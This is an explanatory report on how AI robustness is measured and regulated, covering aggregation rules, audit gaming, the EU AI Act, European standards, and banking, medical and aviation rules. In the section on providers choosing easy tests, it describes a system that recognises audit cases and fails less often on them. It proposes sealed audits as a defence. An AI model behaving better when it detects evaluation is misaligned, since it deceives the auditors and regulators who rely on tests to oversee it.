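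| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The fragile model ranks first under the first two rules. The geometric mean penalises a weak component but can still hide it. Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* multiplies ratings from 0 to 10, so a 0 for a particularly serious risk makes the overall score 0. This works only if the assessor is willing to give a 0, because ratings of 1, 10 and 10 still have a geometric mean of 4.6.

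A "worst-case" score can also be an average that hides the lowest results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes a model's lowest score on each test item across several conditions, then averages these minima over the items. If a model scores 90, 80 and 10 on one item and 70 three times on another, its ordinary average is 65 and its "worst case" is 40, even though its lowest score is 10.

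A true minimum has a statistical problem when two components are nearly equal, because the lowest one changes from one bootstrap draw to the next. When Sokolov and colleagues increased the noise until robustness dropped to the level of accuracy, their two ways of computing the interval disagreed. The bootstrap interval was 27% narrower for the logistic regression and 23% narrower for the random forest, and neither method is guaranteed to be right at a tie. The minimum is also biased downwards. If two components are both truly 0.80, and their estimates are independent with standard errors of 0.03, the lower estimate averages 0.783.

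A better rule, which avoids both problems, sets a separate threshold for each component and requires the component's whole interval to be above that threshold. A model that is too weak on robustness can then pass only through a lucky result on the robustness test, however accurate it is. The drawback is that good models fail more often. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all three 73% of the time.

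### Providers who choose easy tests

A provider who chooses the test conditions can pass without improving the model. Suppose a lender's system misreads 2% of online applications and 10% of scanned ones, and half of all applications are scans. Its real failure rate is 6%, above the limit of 5%. An auditor tests 400 applications and certifies the system if it misreads at most 11. If the auditor samples applications in their true proportions, the system has a 0.2% chance of passing. If the lender declares that only 10% of applications are scans and the auditor uses that proportion instead, the chance rises to about 56%.

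deVadoss studied this in 500 simulated settings with eight kinds of case each. Where the real failure rate was above the limit, systems passed 0.2% of the time if providers declared the true mix and 45.7% of the time if they chose the most favourable declaration. The proposed remedy is a fine that grows with the squared difference between the declared mix and real use. With a heavy enough fine, false passes fell back to 0.2%. It works only if the regulator can see real use, for instance through the logs of a cloud platform.

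A system may also recognise an audit and behave better. If its true failure rate is 6% but it fails 60% less often on audit cases, it passes with a probability of 74%. deVadoss suggests a sealed audit, in which the auditor secretly picks cases from real use in advance, publishes an encrypted record of the choice, and reveals it afterwards. This way, the system can't identify which cases count, and nobody can swap them later. Someone independent still has to judge the outcomes.

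Small groups need separate tests. If the failure rate is 15% for 1% of applicants and 2% for everyone else, the system passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. Certifying the small group separately takes about 312 of its members, which means about 31,200 cases if the auditor samples applicants at random. These figures all come from simulations, and no one has yet tried the remedies on a real system.

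Levy and Perl propose a simpler solution, in which an authority publicly sets the perturbations and the acceptable failure rate before anyone runs a test. Their own method partly undermines this, because it lets the tester narrow the range of perturbations until the model's outputs fit a normal distribution. The certificate must flag the parts of the range left out, but the system may behave worst in those parts.

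Buyers can also examine the benchmark itself. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rates benchmarks by how severe and how likely their possible failures are, including exploitation by a company. It assumes each failure is as likely as possible until the benchmark's developers show what they have done to address it.

### Thresholds and real harm

The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80 in the agent example are illustrations, and there is no evidence that agents scoring above 0.80 cause less harm than agents scoring below it. Most thresholds for AI models lack such evidence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about capability tests, which it calls indicators of risk rather than measures of it.

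One way to link test results to risk is to ask experts. In a pilot study, experts saw which tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark a model could solve, and estimated how much this would help an attacker. An expert might, for example, raise the estimated chance of successfully creating malware by 5%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops this into a full procedure. It breaks an attack into steps and estimates the risk without AI. Experts then judge how test results change each estimate, and a simulation combines their answers into a range of possible losses. The result is still expert opinion, but the assumptions are explicit, so others can dispute them and eventually compare them with real incidents.

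A lender needs less guesswork because it learns which borrowers defaulted and which applications were fraudulent. It can also choose metrics that fit directly into the loss calculation, such as a failure probability or an attack success rate. By contrast, nobody knows how many euros a lender loses when RGR falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

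## What EU law and standards require

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them robust, but it sets no threshold for robustness. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I), or because of its purpose (Annex III). Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness, so the lender's scorer is high-risk, and a lender that builds its own scorer has the duties of a provider.

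### Article 15

The main duty is in Article 15. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish supervisor's robustness guide, reprints its five paragraphs, which come down to this:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
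3. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system or in its environment. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Systems that go on learning after release must also keep biased outputs from distorting their later inputs.
5. Systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The paragraph names poisoned training data and adversarial examples, among other attacks.

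Article 15 contains no number, robustness metric or list of perturbations. A single number would make little sense in a law that covers both toys and credit scoring, since a limit of 8 colour steps per pixel can't be applied to a loan application. But a lender who measures a failure probability of 1 in 1,536 can't tell from the Act whether that is low enough.

Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

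The rule on learning systems matters to lenders because they learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them. If a scorer wrongly refuses self-employed people, the new training data will not show that they would have repaid, so the error persists. Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 4 covers this feedback only in systems that keep learning, although a fixed model can also change the population it serves. They argue that paragraph 1 may still require action on this problem in fixed models, because the problem affects accuracy.

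### Accidents and attacks

Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. The European Commission's expert group did too in 2019, when it put resistance to attacks under "technical robustness", but the first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. Article 15(4) of the Act therefore covers accidental causes of failure, and Article 15(5) covers deliberate ones.

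An income figure that is 0.5 too high on an application falls under paragraph 4 if a clerk mistyped it and probably under paragraph 5 if the applicant lied, though it is debatable whether someone entitled to apply counts as an "unauthorised third party". Testing for typing errors requires random sampling, while testing for fraud requires an attack, so a provider that runs only one of these tests has evidence for only one of the paragraphs.

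Nolte and colleagues find that the division conflicts with older law. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as protection against accidental as well as deliberate threats. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under the 2019 law is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. This suggests that the broad definition also applies to the AI Act, which would leave the boundary between cybersecurity and robustness unclear. The AI Act is also internally inconsistent, because one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) lists resistance to manipulation under technical robustness.

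A recession fits neither paragraph well, because it isn't an attack and is hardly an "error, fault or inconsistency". Nolte and colleagues place changes in the data under robustness, and Recital 75 supports this reading by adding "unexpected situations" to the list. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but EU courts give them a lot of weight. Paragraph 1 is probably the firmer basis, because a scorer that fails in every recession does not perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

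Paragraph 5 also distinguishes AI-specific vulnerabilities from others without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if replacing the AI model with one that doesn't use AI, such as a set of hand-written rules, would remove it. This test works well for invisible changes to the pixels of a photograph, but it excludes the most obvious attack on the credit scorer, because an applicant who overstates income would fool a hand-written formula just as easily. The general duty in paragraph 5 still covers that attack.

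### How robust is robust enough?

"As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "an appropriate level", but Nolte and colleagues interpret the appropriate level for accidents as the highest possible one. Paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient" to attacks, so they conclude that the Act is somewhat stricter about accidents. They attribute the difference to providers having more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do.

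Three words are weak evidence for that inference, and the explanation suits software faults better than recessions, which no provider controls. In practice the difference may be small, because other articles soften both duties. Article 8 refers to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9, on risk management, requires an appropriate balance between the measures and accepts some remaining risk. Without the balance requirement, "as resilient as possible" could oblige a developer to accept a large loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs for a small gain on very noisy ones.

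Article 9 is also the closest the Act comes to setting a threshold. Providers must identify the foreseeable risks, estimate them, reduce them to an acceptable level, and repeat this throughout the system's life. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, which each provider sets for itself beforehand.

The expected-loss calculation in the previous section can't supply that pass mark without changes, because it measures only the lender's financial losses. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A fraudster who gets a loan costs the lender €8,000 but hardly affects any of these, while a typing error that leads to a wrongful refusal may cost the lender very little but do the applicant great harm. For Article 9, the lender needs a second table showing losses to applicants.

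The provider also chooses the metric, and this choice can decide the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants will default. On clean data, the scorer flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 60 other applicants. After a perturbation, it flags only 20 of the defaulters and wrongly flags 40 others. It makes 70 errors in both cases, so accuracy stays at 93%, but the share of defaulters it catches falls from 80% to 40%. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes the model look best, and they want standards to specify how to choose the metric.

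The technical documentation offers some protection because the Act requires it to include the metrics, test logs and signed test reports. An auditor can then see that the provider measured accuracy but not the share of defaulters caught, though the auditor can't see any metric that the provider tried and left out of the documentation.

Nolte and colleagues identify two further problems:

- *Systems and models.* Most robustness research tests models, but Article 15 applies to whole systems, including sensors, databases and user interfaces. They read it as requiring a separate assessment of each component, followed by an aggregation of the results. That can miss failures that arise between components. Suppose a document reader is right 98% of the time and the scorer withstands errors of up to 0.2. Both may pass, but when the reader loses a decimal point and turns 0.5 into 5, neither test shows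 what the scorer will do. The lender also has to test the two together.
- *Consistent performance.* The Act doesn't define "consistently". One candidate from the research literature is a low variance of the robustness score over time. By that measure, a model whose robust accuracy is always 40% is perfectly consistent, and one that improves from 60% to 80% is not. A minimum level that the score must never fall below would be closer to the purpose of the law.

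### General-purpose models

The large models behind chatbots have separate rules, and the EU has not postponed their start date. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing and ensure adequate cybersecurity. A recital lists circumvention of safety measures, which includes jailbreaks, among the threats.

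Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty for accidental causes. A provider has to test whether an attacker can get the model to give dangerous instructions, but not whether a typing error changes its answer to an ordinary question. They suspect this gap is a by-product of the negotiations, since the first draft of the Act didn't cover such models. Their conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks in general, which could include an accidental failure with grave enough consequences, though clearly not everyday inconsistency.

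The English text requires an "adequate" level of protection here and an "appropriate" level in Article 15, which could mean two different standards. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, so the difference is probably unintentional.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. It calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. Tamponi and colleagues criticise both the Code and the Act for not specifying in enough detail how to assess robustness. The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it doesn't create a presumption that the provider complies with the law.

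If a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, Article 15 applies to the whole system, including accidental failures that the model's provider never had to test. The company depends on its supplier for information. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, slightly strengthens the company's position. Anyone who turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one can now demand information about its known limitations and failure modes, as well as technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

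The same amendment introduced a ban that works much like a robustness requirement. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the safeguards are inadequate. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A provider practically has to measure an attack success rate to demonstrate this. The law does not specify how many attempts the test should allow, or whether an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts is "reproducible".

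### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

Commentators give different dates for the amendment's adoption. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts it in June 2026, when the European Parliament voted. The full sequence is as follows:

- 16 June 2026: Parliament adopts its position.
- 29 June: the Council, which represents the member states, approves the text.
- 8 July: signature. This is the official date of the act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.
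- 24 July: publication in the European Union's Official Journal.
- 27 July: entry into force.

The amendment delayed the start of the duties for Annex III systems, such as credit scorers, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, it delayed the start by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reasons given in the amendment are that the technical standards are late and that many countries have yet to set up their supervisory authorities.

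Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender can therefore put a fragile scorer into service in November 2027 and keep using it. If the lender redesigns the scorer to make it more robust, the change may bring it under the Act for the first time, which gives the lender a reason not to make it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

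Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For robustness this is largely true, since the wording of Articles 9 and 15 hasn't changed. Three other changes do affect who has to follow them, and how:

- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.
- For other Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and can then limit duties such as those in Article 15.
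- A system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

The last change widens the difference between how providers can show resistance to attacks and how they can show resistance to accidents. For attacks, a provider can now use a harmonised standard, a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act or compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. No comparable certificates exist for accidents, so providers depend much more on the standard for robustness.

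### The robustness standard

EU product law usually states a goal and leaves the details to standards bodies. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Following it is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't has to prove compliance another way. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards under the AI Act, with an original deadline of 30 April 2025. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, lists five topics from that request to be covered by one "trustworthiness framework": record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

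National experts received a working draft of the framework in November 2024. By September 2025, accuracy and robustness were covered in a separate part, the draft European standard prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), recorded that a comment period on this draft closed on 6 January 2026. AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, still names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

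That is now out of date. The German standards body DIN has a project record, *AI trustworthiness framework*, that lists a separate Part 5 on robustness, which began on 4 August 2026. As of August, the record listed no draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4.

A second DIN record still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a document about transparency. The record therefore doesn't show that a robustness standard is well advanced. Most likely the committee split the old Part 2 and gave its number to transparency, and DIN hasn't updated the title. If each of the five topics in the Commission's request now has its own part, in the original order, then transparency is Part 2, accuracy is Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, which matches the new numbers exactly.

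| Document | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness of AI systems | Project opened in August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems | Separate part, stage not stated |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft sent to CEN members for enquiry in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical tests of neural networks | Draft international standard, February 2026 |

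If this reading is right, the robustness standard was near the start of its formal process sixteen months before the first duties begin. The experts can reuse their work on the old Part 2, but 21 months passed between the first working draft of the framework and the opening of Part 5. They still have to produce a draft, send it out for enquiry, revise it and get it approved, and the Commission then has to cite it. The standard may well not be ready by December 2027, but the duties will start even if it isn't, unless the EU postpones them again.

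The standard for attacks is further along. Its draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), reached the enquiry stage in May. The standards keep Article 15's separation of errors from attacks, so a lender who wants to test a scorer against both typing errors and fraud will need two documents.

Until then, the documents on neural networks are the nearest substitute. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) shows that Europe adopted the first, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, as a technical report, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Tamponi and colleagues incorrectly describe it as an existing harmonised standard. The third part, on statistical methods, has since become a draft international standard, according to DIN. The series covers only neural networks, but a lender that uses boosted trees can still borrow its methods.

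### The Spanish guide

AESIA's guide is the most detailed advice on Article 15 from a supervisor that this section draws on. It came out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies tried out the Act's requirements, and it isn't binding. Its assessment of robustness has six steps:

1. Decide how robust the system has to be, to what, and by which metrics.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a mixture.
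3. Run them, and record the data and the outputs.
4. Compare the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them, including how they have changed over time.
6. Decide. If robustness is insufficient, return to whichever step can fix the problem.

The guide illustrates this with a system that ranks employees for promotion. The design team sets thresholds for four properties (reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance), creates separate validation data for each, and repeats the cycle until the system reaches the desired robustness. Although the guide doesn't mention it, the final test should use fresh data, because repeated tests on the same data make a lucky pass more likely. The team also shouldn't be allowed to lower the thresholds in step 6, because Article 9 requires providers to define them in advance.

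The test that randomly changes 5% of the words comes from the guide's other example, the classifier of false police reports. The risk analysis found that a single keyword might change the classification, and that classifying a genuine report as false would be especially serious. The provider therefore selects equal numbers of genuine and false reports from the verification data, makes altered versions of each using words from a general list, and compares the classifier's outputs.

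AESIA does not explain why it chose 5%. More importantly, it sets no pass mark and does not say how many versions of each report to test. In a 200-word report, the test changes 10 words. If the classification depends on one particular word, each version has a 5% chance of changing it, so the provider needs 59 versions for a 95% chance of changing it at least once. Errors caused by adding a keyword are even harder to find. If the new words come from a list of 10,000, a given keyword appears in about one version in 1,000.

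Random replacement is therefore an inefficient way to look for dependence on keywords. Deleting each word in turn takes only 200 runs for the same report and tests every word. Adding suspected keywords one at a time would test whether their presence changes the output.

The results for genuine and false reports also need to be given separately. An overall flip rate of 5% could mean 8% for genuine reports and 2% for false ones, or the opposite, and according to the guide, errors on genuine reports are much worse. The test covers only accidental variation. Deliberately wording a false report to get past the classifier falls under paragraph 5.

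AESIA adds what it calls an incomplete formal method for the same classifier. The provider takes a control group of reports, counts how often certain words occur in them, and constructs a function of those counts that classifies every report in the group correctly. The provider then compares the classifier's predictions with the function's on reports inside and outside the group. This can be a useful cross-check, but it proves nothing about robustness. The function may misclassify reports outside the control group, and the two may agree because they rely on the same keywords. A formal method in the sense of ISO/IEC 24029-2 has to establish a property for every input in a stated domain.

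The guide's list of robustness metrics has a similar weakness. It consists mostly of ordinary performance measures, such as the F1 score, AUROC and root mean squared error. These measure robustness only if the provider computes them on perturbed inputs and compares the result with the original score or a fixed minimum. The advice on perturbations is better. For example, to test a camera system against a realistic accident such as water drops on the lens, the provider needs a function that adds drops to an image, with a bounded severity parameter that serves as the perturbation budget.

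The guide's most practical advice is about what should happen when robustness fails. Providers should document minimum acceptable values for their metrics and the ranges of inputs and outputs for which these hold. If the system drops below a minimum, it should alert a person, and if nobody responds within a safe time, it should shut itself down. Providers should repeat the evaluation after every relevant change or retraining. For the promotion system, the foreseeable fault is missing data, which would put employees with incomplete records at a disadvantage. To remedy this, the provider flags everyone with less information than average and produces a second ranking using estimates for the missing entries.

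In the police example, officers correct the classifier's mistakes, and the corrections go into later training data. This could create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 covers. If officers rarely investigate reports that the classifier has marked as false, they will rarely discover that any were genuine, and the worst errors will be missing from the corrections. Investigating a random sample of the rejected reports would help find these errors.

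The guide is wrong to suggest licences such as the Hippocratic License under "certification of model robustness". These licences restrict what people may use software for, and they contain no evidence about how the software responds to a perturbation.

### General or sector-specific standards

The framework behind prEN 18229 is meant for all sectors. Tamponi and colleagues think such general standards leave too many choices to the provider, because the perturbations that matter differ between systems. A self-driving car needs protection against attacks, while an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus spreads may not need it. A medical scanner's software may have to cope with different machines, patient sizes and radiation doses. Image systems are naturally tested with noise and blur, and text systems with typing errors and substituted words. A provider with only a general standard has to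 make these choices alone, and can make them arbitrarily or in its own favour.

They propose several layers. General standards would define terms and principles. Beneath them, standards for each domain would name the relevant risks, place them in the system's lifecycle and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would collect these standards, along with benchmarks and lessons from trial projects, and providers could propose new methods for it. This is meant to solve a second problem, which is that standards take years to change while attacks and models change in months.

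The case for general standards is partly practical. The standards bodies haven't yet finished one robustness standard, and writing a separate one for each sector would take longer. New uses of AI often don't belong to an established sector, and a company that sells the same document reader to lenders, hospitals and employers would have to follow several sector standards. Many rules of good measurement also apply in every sector, such as stating the perturbation and its budget, fixing the threshold before the test, trying more than one attack, and reporting an error margin. A general standard could make these rules compulsory without setting any numbers, and that would be a large improvement on Article 15.

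Tamponi and colleagues don't dispute the need for such a layer, but they argue that it isn't enough. This seems right, since a general standard can require a threshold but can't determine whether 5% of words or 8 colour steps is a sensible budget. However, their main example suggests a problem with standards by sector. Both of the systems they compare classify medical images, yet researchers tested one against attacks and the other on a new population. A single standard for medical AI would still have to choose between these tests or require both. Standards would probably be more useful if they covered something narrower than a sector, such as "classifying chest X-rays from several hospitals".

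The repository also needs an independent editor. Providers know the most about how their systems fail, but they have an interest in adding tests that their own systems pass. If any listed method counts as good practice, a provider can pick the easiest one.

The 2026 amendment is a partial move towards layered standards. It requires the Commission to request standards that build on the general AI standards and combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product law. This will help makers of Annex I products such as medical devices and toys. Credit scoring, hiring and the other uses in Annex III are high-risk because of their purpose, and most have no corresponding product law, so their providers will have to rely mainly on the general standards.

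## Requirements in banking, medicine and aviation, and outside the EU

Bank supervisors were asking for robustness tests long before the AI Act. In 2011 US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. In April 2026 they replaced it with a shorter text that does not mention the main robustness tests in SR 11-7.

### Sensitivity analysis, stress testing and validation

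The old guidance still has the clearest description of these tests. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), one agency's version of the 2011 text, recommends sensitivity analysis, in which a bank makes small changes to a model's inputs and parameters and checks that the outputs stay within an expected range. It also recommends stress testing the model on a wide range of values, including extreme ones, to find out where it becomes unstable or inaccurate. (This is different from a bank stress test, which uses models to estimate what a recession would cost the bank.)

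The FDIC advised banks to vary several inputs at once, and the credit scorer shows why. The applicant's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 if either income or savings alone drops by 0.2, and to 0.7 if only debt rises by 0.2, so the lender still approves the applicant after any one of these changes. All three changes together lower the score to −0.1, and the lender refuses. If a model's inputs interact, the joint effect can also be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

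In independent validation, people with no stake in the result check the developers' evidence and run further tests. The FDIC wanted these validators to have the authority to challenge developers and enough influence for the bank to act on their findings. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved the deficiencies. The bank was to reject any model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix.

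A bank can't rely on a model's users to report its errors, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has little reason to report that the model approves too many people.

### The texts in force in late 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal banking agencies, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It suggests testing a model on data from outside the training sample or from another period, and comparing alternative assumptions, but it mentions neither sensitivity analysis nor extreme inputs. It drops the earlier expectation of a review at least once a year, and it allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validating it, with suitable controls such as limits on its use.

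The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Large banks will probably keep running sensitivity analyses, since they have the staff and software, but a validator who wants one can no longer cite the guidance as recommending it.

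The UK text is more specific. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its detailed principles, in *Model risk management principles for banks*, require developers to test a model on past data from varied economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios. The scenario tests include a sensitivity analysis to find the model's "operating boundaries", within which its performance should be acceptable.

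A footnote defines these boundaries differently, as the range of the data used to fit the model, including how the inputs varied together. The two definitions can give different boundaries. If a lender fitted its default model to years with unemployment between 4% and 8%, the upper boundary is 8% under the footnote's definition, but a sensitivity analysis might show that the model is already unreliable at 7%. Using the narrower range would be prudent. Including how inputs vary together is useful because it places an applicant with a very low income and a very large mortgage outside the boundaries, even if other applicants have had each figure separately.

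The bank's board sets the thresholds for acceptable performance and the tolerance for errors. Validators who are independent of the developers review the sensitivity analysis, and the bank repeats the analysis while the model is in use. If the model has significant deficiencies, the bank should consider restricting it or prohibiting some of its uses. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), these banks have also had to assess the models behind their stress tests against the same principles since 16 April 2026.

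*Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017), from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, applies until OSFI's *Guideline E-23* replaces it on 1 May 2027. For models whose failure could quickly cause large losses, the 2017 guideline calls for measures such as stress testing and sensitivity analysis. The bank sets a limit on how poorly a model may perform and escalates any breach to people who can restrict the model. *Guideline E-23* extends to insurers and explicitly covers machine learning. It keeps the independent review and the thresholds but no longer mentions stress testing or sensitivity analysis.

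| Text | In force | Robustness tests it mentions | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | since April 2026 | neither sensitivity analysis nor stress testing of models | excluded |
| UK, SS1/23 | since May 2024 | sensitivity analysis and scenario tests | covered by a broad definition of "model" |
| Canada, E-23 of 2017 | until the end of April 2027 | sensitivity analysis and stress testing | probably covered only if the output is a quantitative estimate |
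| Canada, new E-23 | from May 2027 | neither | not mentioned, but probably covered |

From May 2027, the UK text will therefore be the only one of the three in which supervisors ask for sensitivity analysis by name. The North American supervisors have moved towards general principles, which suit more kinds of model but give banks less guidance on how to test them.

### Generative AI in banks

The 2011 US guidance covered only models with quantitative output, so it probably never applied to most chatbots, which output text. A footnote in the new guidance excludes all generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", but other machine learning models remain covered. A bank that replaced its statistical credit scorer with a language model would therefore move the same credit decision outside the guidance's scope, even though the language model is harder to test.

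The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools. The US agencies also plan to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI, but had not yet done so as of July 2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The UK definition of a model includes qualitative output, and the principles apply regardless of technology, so a chatbot that informs business decisions is covered. At meetings with the Bank of England (2026), several participants from banks and insurers said that their traditional approach to validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what the whole system does.

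The argument is sound as far as it goes, though firms have an interest in lighter validation. Nobody can inspect a large language model's weights the way a validator inspects a regression. Measures such as consistency under rewording and attack success rate don't require that kind of inspection, but somebody has to choose the rewordings and attacks, and the principles give no guidance on that choice.

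### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks evidence before a device goes on sale, whereas a bank supervisor mostly relies on the bank's own validators. The FDA's main document on testing AI devices is a draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft recommends that an application to market a device include performance validation and a risk management plan, among other documents.

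The draft asks the manufacturer to test the device on data independent of the training data, report results for subgroups of patients with a measure of uncertainty, and show that repeated measurements agree. Its cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", altering inputs to cause a wrong result, among the threats to consider. It also recommends security tests such as feeding the software malformed inputs. The draft doesn't prescribe a set of image corruptions or a perturbation budget, so a manufacturer of X-ray software has to decide which changes in scanner or patient position to test.

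The draft sets no general limit either. The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough for that device and its intended use. Many devices reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are as safe and effective as one already on sale. In those cases, how robust the new device must be depends on how robust the older one was.

The draft is probably not final yet. The FDA has placed it on its agenda's "B-list", which is for final guidances that the agency will publish if it has the resources. In October, Taylor (2026) reported the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA's work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate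 them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer agree future changes to a model with the agency in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each new version has to pass and the acceptance criteria. For example, if the plan for a tumour detector requires it to find at least 90% of tumours in images from a new type of scanner and a retrained version finds 88%, the manufacturer can't release that version under the plan. Among these regimes, this is the closest to a robustness threshold with an automatic consequence, but it applies only if the manufacturer puts such a test in the plan.

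### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks more directly for perturbation evidence. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist pilots and other staff or work alongside them. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is meant to work in. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, these might include distance, light and weather.

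The applicant then has to verify the trained model's stability and robustness. Stability concerns small variations in the input, such as sensor noise, and the applicant has to provide evidence of it across the whole domain. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, including rare combinations at the edge of the domain and inputs beyond it. EASA accepts that formal methods may contribute to the evidence for networks they can handle.

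The applicant has to verify both properties again after converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. The conversion can change the rounding errors, so a proof for the original model may not hold for the converted one.

EASA sets no minimum robust accuracy. Instead, a safety assessment of the aircraft limits the probability of each failure, with lower limits for more dangerous failures. The applicant has to work out how well the model must perform for the aircraft to meet these limits, and EASA reviews the argument before approving the system. As with the 10^−9 limit for emergency braking, testing alone can't confirm that a system meets the strictest limits, so designers also need independent sensors, conventional software that checks the model's output, or a pilot who can take over in time.

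The concept paper isn't binding. EASA began to turn this kind of guidance into formal regulatory material with a proposal in November 2025.

### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which companies in any sector can use. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should also behave in ways that minimise harm. By this definition, a model that scores applications and passes unusual ones to a person may be more robust than one that guesses, even if it decides fewer cases.

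In the framework's "Measure" function, NIST asks organisations to document how far a system's results generalise beyond the conditions it was developed under, to show that it can fail safely, and to evaluate its security and resilience. It also asks that people who didn't build the system take part in the assessments. Each organisation chooses its own metrics, tests and acceptable level of risk, and decides whether to go ahead after a poor result.

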